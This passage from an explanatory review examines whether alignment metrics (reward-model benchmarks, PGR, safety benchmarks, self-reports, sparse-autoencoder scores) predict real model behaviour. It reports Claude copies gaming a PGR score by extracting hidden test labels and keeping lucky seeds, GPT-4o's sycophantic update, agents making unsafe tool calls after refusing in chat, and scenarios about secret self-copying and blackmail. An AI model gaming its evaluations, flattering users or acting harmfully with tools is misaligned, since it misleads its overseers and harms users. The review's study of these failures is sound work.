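points of gold score, or half a point when the variances are equal. The proxy would then exaggerate every gain, but the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a distribution shift. As optimisation goes on, the assistant's replies look less and less like those in the proxy's training data. If longer replies were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

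Over-optimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fitted assistants trained directly on preferences, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for the length of replies didn't prevent the over-optimisation.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. With *M* comparisons and a limit *K* on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

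√(min(ln *M*, *K*)).

This closely fitted their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Once *K* reaches about ln *M*, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

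These formulas are among the better forecasts in alignment research, but they describe how well one reward model agrees with another. A gold model also leaves out any mistakes people make about which reply serves them best. Developers of real assistants have no gold score to track during training, so they rely on benchmark accuracy to choose a reward model.

### Benchmark accuracy and the finished assistant

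*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests this practice most directly (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The researchers took nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench, the first reward-model benchmark, and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The copies differed only in the reward model. Llama wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used the reply that the reward model scored highest and a lower-scoring one for DPO. They then put the nine assistants on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies, and collected 12,190 votes.

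The table shows each assistant's Arena score next to its reward model's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correct answers | Arena score of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
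| None (original Llama) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine assistants scored slightly below the original Llama, though within the margin of error of about 10 points. A developer who chose the reward model behind one of those four for its RewardBench score would have paid for a round of training without measurable improvement. The differences among all nine were modest. The largest gap in the table, 44 points, means that people would prefer the better assistant about 56% of the time.

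Across the nine reward models, RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with Arena scores. The researchers had chosen only models near the top of RewardBench, so it could still be useful for telling good reward models from bad ones, but a developer choosing a reward model would be looking at the top too. The accuracies in the table correlate at about 0.6 with the Arena scores, which drops to about 0.3 without Athene 70B. Mathur and colleagues found the same outlier problem in translation.

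Frick and colleagues built a new benchmark from their results. Its best measure, accuracy at predicting the votes of Chatbot Arena users, correlated at 0.77 with the Arena scores. They also found that a reward model's results in its weakest subjects predicted the outcome better than its average did, possibly because training exploits any weakness. These figures probably overstate how well the benchmark predicts. The researchers compared many measures on only nine assistants, so the best one would look good partly by chance. The benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Frick and some of the other researchers had also helped develop Athene, which took the top two places.

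In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled experiment. They made ten reward models from the same data by reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. They measured how much optimising against a proxy raised the gold score, as a share of the gain from optimising against the gold model itself. This share had a rank correlation with the proxy's accuracy of 0.75 for best-of-*n* sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Even so, proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different assistants.

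How well subject-specific accuracy predicted later results depended even more on the training method. A proxy reward model's accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with later results on mathematics under best-of-*n* sampling, but only 0.15 under PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt affect one another during PPO training. Their ten reward models started from the same network and differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong, so they were probably easier to rank than the varied models a developer chooses from.

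*RewardBench 2* tested the same difference between methods on a larger scale. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results on seven tests when each reward model picked the best of 16 replies. The researchers also trained assistants by PPO with 17 reward models, and found that the benchmark could be used to rule out poor reward models but not to pick the best. The weakest reward models produced worse assistants, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, as long as they suited the training set-up. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the assistant, even if it had one of the top scores.

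*R-Align* (2026) found a more serious failure, in which neither benchmark results nor training scores predicted that an assistant would get worse. It compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that had similar results on three benchmarks, using each to train a copy of the same assistant. The training score rose steadily for both copies. The one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, coding and following instructions, but the average score on these tests collapsed for the one trained with RRM-32B.

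### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model gives the better reply the higher score. Best-of-*n* sampling depends only on how replies rank, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference between scores, because an assistant learns faster from a large difference than from a small one.

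Suppose an assistant is equally likely to write a good reply or a bad one. One reward model always scores the good reply higher, but only by 0.01. Another gets 80% of the pairs right, and its two scores always differ by 1 point. On average, the good reply scores 0.01 points higher under the first model and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points higher under the second, so the assistant at first improves 60 times as fast with the second. With unlimited training, the first would produce the better assistant, because it never scores a bad reply above a good one. But developers usually stop after a few passes through the prompts, partly to avoid over-optimisation.

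Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example, and developers do put reward models on a common scale. That doesn't help if a reward model spreads its scores widely over replies in general but barely distinguishes between the ones this particular assistant tends to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, therefore looked at reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across an assistant's own replies to a prompt. They proved that the time an assistant needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

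(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

They tested the idea on Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, using another reward model's "gold" scores in place of human judgments. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of replies. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance. Training with this sixth model improved the language model much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, even training on the original gold scores worked less well than training on a proxy reward model. The table shows how each property of the six reward models correlated with the gain in gold score after one pass.

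| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the true gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the assistant's own replies | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on replies from other models | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative figures for accuracy depend on the choice of reward models, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. They designed one of the six to be accurate but slow at training assistants. The experiment shows that a more accurate reward model can train an assistant less effectively, but not how often developers encounter such a model. Accuracy still matters in longer training, where the gold score of assistants trained on a proxy levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

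The researchers then used four public reward models to train several assistants. The best reward model differed between assistants, so a single leaderboard is unlikely to identify the best one for all of them. Training with the highest-variance reward model produced the largest increase in that model's own score, but the gold score didn't rise as much because the reward model was inaccurate.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy for reward-model benchmarks that weight each error by how much harm it would do in training, since some errors are harmless or even helpful. These versions usually correlated better with the finished assistant's performance than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

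### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI asked users directly when it tested an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

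Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved:

- Its offline tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used it. They seemed to like it.
- Experts who spent time talking to the model were less happy. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

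OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

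The A/B test was the indicator closest to real use, because real users asked their own questions. It failed because it measured whether people liked the replies at the time, while OpenAI wanted to know whether the model was good for them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the A/B test used, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test.

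The experts' unease turned out to be the best warning, but one case is little evidence that such impressions are reliable. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that prove to be fine. It also gave no figures for the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results looked good.

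### Performance gap recovered

Ratings will be less useful still when models do work that people can't judge. Research on weak-to-strong supervision studies this problem with today's models. A weak model stands in for people and labels training examples, making many mistakes. A stronger model then learns from those labels. Researchers want the strong model to do better than its teacher, and they measure this by performance gap recovered (PGR):

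PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*),

where *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after it has learned from the weak labels, and *C* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% right, the strong model gets 65% after learning from it, and correct labels would have brought the strong model to 80%, then PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

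In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike gives PGR as a reason to think that progress in this area is measurable. Calculating *C* requires correct labels, though, and the experiments imitate a situation in which nobody has them. PGR can therefore help researchers choose a method on today's problems, but they have to hope that the method also works on problems where they can't check the answers.

A clear, automatic score also makes the problem suitable for automated research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise PGR. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, as a reward model does. Some of the test questions came from *RewardBench 2*. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods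 and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

Some of the gains in the wider project came from cheating. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes several tricks that none of them had predicted. On mathematics problems, Claude noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak model. On coding problems, it ran the programs to see whether they worked. It also trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Because Claude could submit predictions as often as it liked, it could also work out the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

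Limiting submissions didn't solve this unless the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on different data from the same subject wasn't enough either, because some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also scored well on the harder questions the researchers had set aside as a check. The researchers therefore developed methods only on the chat task and kept mathematics and coding for testing.

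### From test tasks to production

The two leading methods from the chat task had mixed success on new subjects. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, it relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much poorer for code. A high PGR in one subject was some evidence of a high PGR in another, but a developer would still have had to test each new subject.

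The most important test of this way of measuring progress used Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, and Anthropic's production training system. The researchers adapted a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The method estimates how often the weak model is wrong on each kind of example, combines these estimates with the strong model's own predictions, and corrects the labels before training. On unseen examples of helpful and unhelpful replies, it raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the range of random variation.

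Anthropic's summary calls the method in this test the most effective one Claude had found, but the full report calls it one of the top methods and lists higher scores for others. The method that scored the headline 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tested in production.

One failed attempt can't establish that PGR is a poor guide to production training. The researchers suspect that they got too little out of the strong model because they asked it only for a one-token choice between two replies, with no room to reason first. Its preferences were then too weak to correct many labels. Another method or a better version of this one might work. But Sonnet 4 was also larger than the models on which PGR had been measured, and a developer would use PGR the same way, measuring it on small models to decide how to train large ones. The published evidence on that use so far is one attempt with no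 detectable benefit.

A follow-up in August 2026 used outcomes closer to the behaviour alignment researchers care about. Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best method against deception also improved results on Petri, the automated audit, and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These are harder tests than the benchmark Claude was trying to improve, but Petri is itself an indicator, and the experiment didn't measure how the models behaved with real users.

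## Safety benchmarks and general capability

A model can score higher on a benchmark for truthfulness or ethics just because it is more capable, without any alignment research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often safety benchmarks have this weakness. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress, intentionally or not. If a safety benchmark mostly measures capability, a developer can improve its safety record by making a model larger, and researchers who try to raise the score may end up doing ordinary capability work.

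### Extracting a capability score

To test this, the researchers needed a single number for each model's general capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the results on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models. If *b*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled result on benchmark *j*, the capability score is

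*c*ᵢ = *w*₁*b*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*b*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*b*ᵢ₁₂,

where the squares of the weights add up to 1 and the weights make the variance of *c* as large as possible. This one score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results, because a model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others.

Finally, Ren and colleagues scored each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score.

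| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that a language model judges to be good | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
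| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The researchers concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

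Small choices in design could decide which half a benchmark fell into. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is an example. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score, for which lower is better, adds together two things:

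E[(*a* − *c*)²] + E[*a*(1 − *a*)],

where *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is how often it is right at that confidence. The first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always certain and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is better.

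### What follows from a high correlation

A benchmark that closely tracks capability is a poor measure of what safety research has achieved, but it could still predict harm. For example, a medical chatbot that knows more may give fewer dangerous answers. A safety benchmark that mostly tests knowledge would then predict the chatbot's safety quite well, though a capability score might predict it equally well.

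Partial correlation measures what the benchmark adds. If *r* with two letters is the correlation between two of benchmark (*b*), outcome (*o*) and capability (*c*), the partial correlation is

(*r*_bo − *r*_bc *r*_oc) / √((1 − *r*_bc²)(1 − *r*_oc²)).

Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.7 with safe behaviour in real use. If the benchmark's correlation with safe behaviour is 0.56, its partial correlation controlling for capability is zero, so it predicts safe behaviour fairly well but adds nothing to what capability already predicts. If the benchmark's correlation with safe behaviour is instead 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.33, so the benchmark improves the prediction. Ren and colleagues measured only the correlation between benchmarks and capability, so their results can't distinguish between the two cases.

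A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still help compare safety methods on a single model. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, but doubt that people will limit such benchmarks to that use. The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions with clear answers as a contrast to its ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind has reported results on the clear questions as a safety metric, although their correlation with capability is 0.77.

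A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark useful either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random numbers would have a correlation of about zero with capability and would predict nothing. A strongly negative correlation leaves as little room for new information as a strongly positive one. WMDP is a knowledge test with the score reversed, so more capable models tend to do worse on it. Making a model more capable therefore won't improve its WMDP score, but for an ordinary model the score adds little to what its capability already indicates.

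### Results on newer models

Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. In a 2026 comparison, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were still more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks on the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was negative. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

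One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

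How AI agents behave seems to depend less on capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined two knowledge tests into a capability score for about 20 models from 2024 and 2025. This score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Across a larger set of about 40 models, the last two correlations were −0.16 and 0.34, though chance could explain both changes. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. A good safety benchmark could therefore predict a lot about agents' behaviour that capability does not.

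The best evidence that a safety benchmark can measure something beyond general capability comes from AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13. AgentHarm also scores an agent as safe if it attempts a harmful task and fails. This may have helped Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least knowledgeable models, get the best AgentHarm score in a comparison of 18 models.

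The same study shows that small samples can mislead. In R-Judge, models judge whether records of other agents show unsafe behaviour. Across seven models, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model correctly judged harmless. This suggested a trade-off between avoiding harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

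### Known risks and pass rates

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still miss the failures that matter. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) cover only predefined risks, typically with fixed prompts for known problems such as toxicity. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate. Only two had designs that could reveal unforeseen risks.

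Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) reduce safety to pass or fail, which loses information about severity. A model that is rude in 5% of its replies gets the same score as one that explains how to make a poison in 5%. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. They examined how the benchmarks were built but didn't test whether scores predicted later harm.

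A combined safety score can be less predictive than some of the tests in it. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.04 between models' combined score on nine fixed safety tests and their resistance to newly generated attacks. Each of the seven refusal tests correlated positively with that resistance, but the two content moderation tests correlated negatively, because models that refuse harmful requests give a moderation classifier little to flag and so score badly. Qwen 3.5 models, for example, resisted 98–99% of the new attacks but scored about 42% on one of the moderation tests.

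### A general alignment factor

One overall score would make more sense if good behaviours tended to go together, and *Pressure Reveals Character* reports that they do. It tested 24 models in 904 scenarios, many of which involved several rounds of pressure or simulated tools, and used a language model to score the models from 1 to 5 on 37 behaviours. In the same kind of analysis that Ren and colleagues had used for capability, a single component accounted for 60.2% of the variation between models, and the next for 7.8%. If this reflects a general tendency to behave well, developers could test a few behaviours and infer how a model will handle others, including some that nobody has tested.

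Much of the factor may be capability. Among the 19 models with a score on a published capability index, the correlation between the factor and that score was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variation in the factor. The rest could be a real disposition, or some developers may have put more work into every kind of safety training. It could also come from the test's design, since all 37 behaviours shared a format and a judge, and Desai and colleagues had found that a shared format can matter more than a shared subject. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's on 50 scenarios, but the judge rarely identified the same specific failures as people did.

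Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative weight in the factor, at −0.11. The paper takes this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But a score of 5 on its scale means good behaviour, so a negative weight would mean that models that did better overall handled self-preservation slightly worse. With 24 models, a weight this small could easily be due to chance. Either way, a good overall score was no evidence that a model would accept being shut down or replaced, which is one of the main things alignment researchers want to know. The factor also describes only how test results relate to one another, not how models behave in real use.

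### What models say and what they do

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to predict what agents would do. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must answer whether it would. A real agent might find the news in one email among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip. It would have to notice the email, work out what it meant and think of copying itself, without a prompt that drew attention to the moral choice. The agent would also act over many steps, with tools and a memory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary.

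*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-reports directly by measuring how often models misbehaved or made mistakes under different conditions and asking each model to predict its own rates. It used nine evaluations, some of them with agents. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. The table shows how well different predictions tracked the measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations.

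| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's self-report from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's self-report after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and much worse than looking at what other models had done. Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

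These correlations compare situations for one model at a time. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tests whether self-reports can rank models by comparing how altruistic 24 models claimed to be with how often they chose the altruistic option. The correlation was 0.36, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.66. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic and made the altruistic choice 65.6% of the time. That gap is hard to interpret because a self-rating on a seven-point scale isn't a forecast of how often a model will choose altruistically. The study also measured behaviour only through another question, which asked the model to advise a friend by answering A or B.

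Self-reports may still pick up large changes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models described themselves as misaligned after training made them so, and their descriptions changed after further training realigned them.

Refusing a harmful request is closer to real behaviour than describing a hypothetical choice, but a model that refuses in chat may still carry out the request when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on matching versions of 384 harmful requests, first in ordinary chat and then with tools for tasks such as wiring money or changing a student's grade. Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

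| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all requests | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |

Each model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call on a request it had refused in chat, but chat refusal rates were of little use for choosing between models. Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, yet Qwen made nearly twice as many unsafe calls. Across the five models, the rank correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe calls is −0.1. Part of the gap between chat and tool use may come from wording, because the tool-use versions of the requests named the tool to use. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls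 doesn't necessarily reflect caution, since it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

System prompts also affected the results. When Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders, the share of refused requests that still led to an unsafe call fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. Tests without the reminders would not have shown this difference.

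Other studies have also found that models can refuse a harmful request in text and still act on it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a test in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), about a third of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. That study also trained models on written refusals to 80 harmful requests to test whether they would then make fewer harmful calls. Some did and handled harmless requests as before, but Llama 3.2 3B also used its tool less often for harmless requests.

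## Sparse-autoencoder scores and probe accuracy

A model can refuse a harmful request in writing and still carry it out with a tool, so tests of what models write can miss misbehaviour. Interpretability researchers instead study the activations inside the model. Two of their main tools have scores that are easy to improve. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into simpler parts, and researchers score it on how accurately it can rebuild the activations from only a few of those parts. They score probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, on accuracy.

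### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token it reads, a layer of a language model produces a vector *x* of a few thousand numbers, which rarely mean anything individually. A sparse autoencoder rewrites *x* as a sum of a few "features" from a much longer list. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept, such as "mentions of living rooms". Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out the basic design. An encoder calculates how active each feature is,

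*h* = ReLU(*W*_E *x* + *b*_E),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the active features,

*x̂* = *W*_D *h* + *b*_D.

Training looks for the weights that minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*h*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the activity of all the features, so a larger *λ* pushes more of them to zero. No one specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent. After training, a language model usually writes a description of each feature from the texts that activate it.

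Developers of new designs mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. Sparsity is the average number of active features per token, written L0. One measure of reconstruction replaces *x* with *x̂* inside the model and checks how well the model still predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (*H** − *H*₀) / (*H*_orig − *H*₀),

where *H*_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, *H** is its loss with the rebuilt activations and *H*₀ is its loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the autoencoder recovers 7.6/8, or 95%.

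An autoencoder can score well on both measures without learning meaningful features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that one with an unlimited number of features could give every possible activation its own. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and explain nothing. Sparsity can also distort the features, a problem called absorption. For example, a text about a pig should activate both "pig" and "mammal". The autoencoder gets a better sparsity score if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pigs" instead, because then only one has to be active. But anyone who uses the second feature to find texts about mammals will miss the ones about pigs. Similarly, a feature for words beginning with S might detect 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

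Interpretability researchers had already seen that an explanation can look right without reflecting what a model learned. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, which should have changed the maps completely. Some popular methods produced almost the same maps as before. Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in 2025. By the usual automatic score, features from language models with random weights were about as interpretable as features from trained ones.

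### Whether better scores meant better autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. One measure, RAVEL, tests whether changing a few features can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

With fewer than 100 active features, the BatchTopK design was best at reconstruction and the Matryoshka design came fifth, yet Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures, including RAVEL and absorption. The original ReLU design ranked last at reconstruction, and the other designs also beat it on most of the remaining measures. As with reward-model benchmarks, reconstruction scores could be used to rule out a poor design but not to pick the best one.

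Reconstruction also poorly predicted the effects of making autoencoders larger. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and the automatic interpretability score. But absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and most designs became worse at separating concepts.

Some of SAEBench's other measures have also proved unreliable. Chanin (2026), who helped build the benchmark, audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that two, SCR and TPP, should not be used at all. At some settings, autoencoders scored lower on both the longer they trained. Two of Matryoshka's five wins were on these measures, so the case against reconstruction scores is somewhat weaker than it first looked, although the wins on RAVEL, absorption and concept detection remain.

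Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, to imitate the small comparisons that researchers usually make. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction is therefore the most precise score available, which may help explain why researchers kept using it, but a precise score isn't necessarily a good measure of usefulness.

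*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct check on several years of improving scores. The researchers classified texts using features from each of eight sparse-autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. Those designs had clearly improved at reconstruction, so the researchers add in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

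### Comparisons with simpler methods

An autoencoder could have mediocre scores and still be worth using if it did something that simpler methods couldn't. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts on two small Gemma models from Google. The tasks were detecting whether a text contained a concept and steering, which means changing the model's activations so that it works the concept into its answer. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 2, taking account of fluency and whether they still followed the user's instructions.

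| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
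| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the failure at detection came from using descriptions to choose features. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples instead, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as counting words, but steering didn't improve. Across the nine methods they tested on both tasks, the rank correlation between detection and steering was only 0.33. Linear probes were nearly the best detectors and among the worst at steering, so an accurate probe doesn't necessarily give researchers a way to change what it detects.

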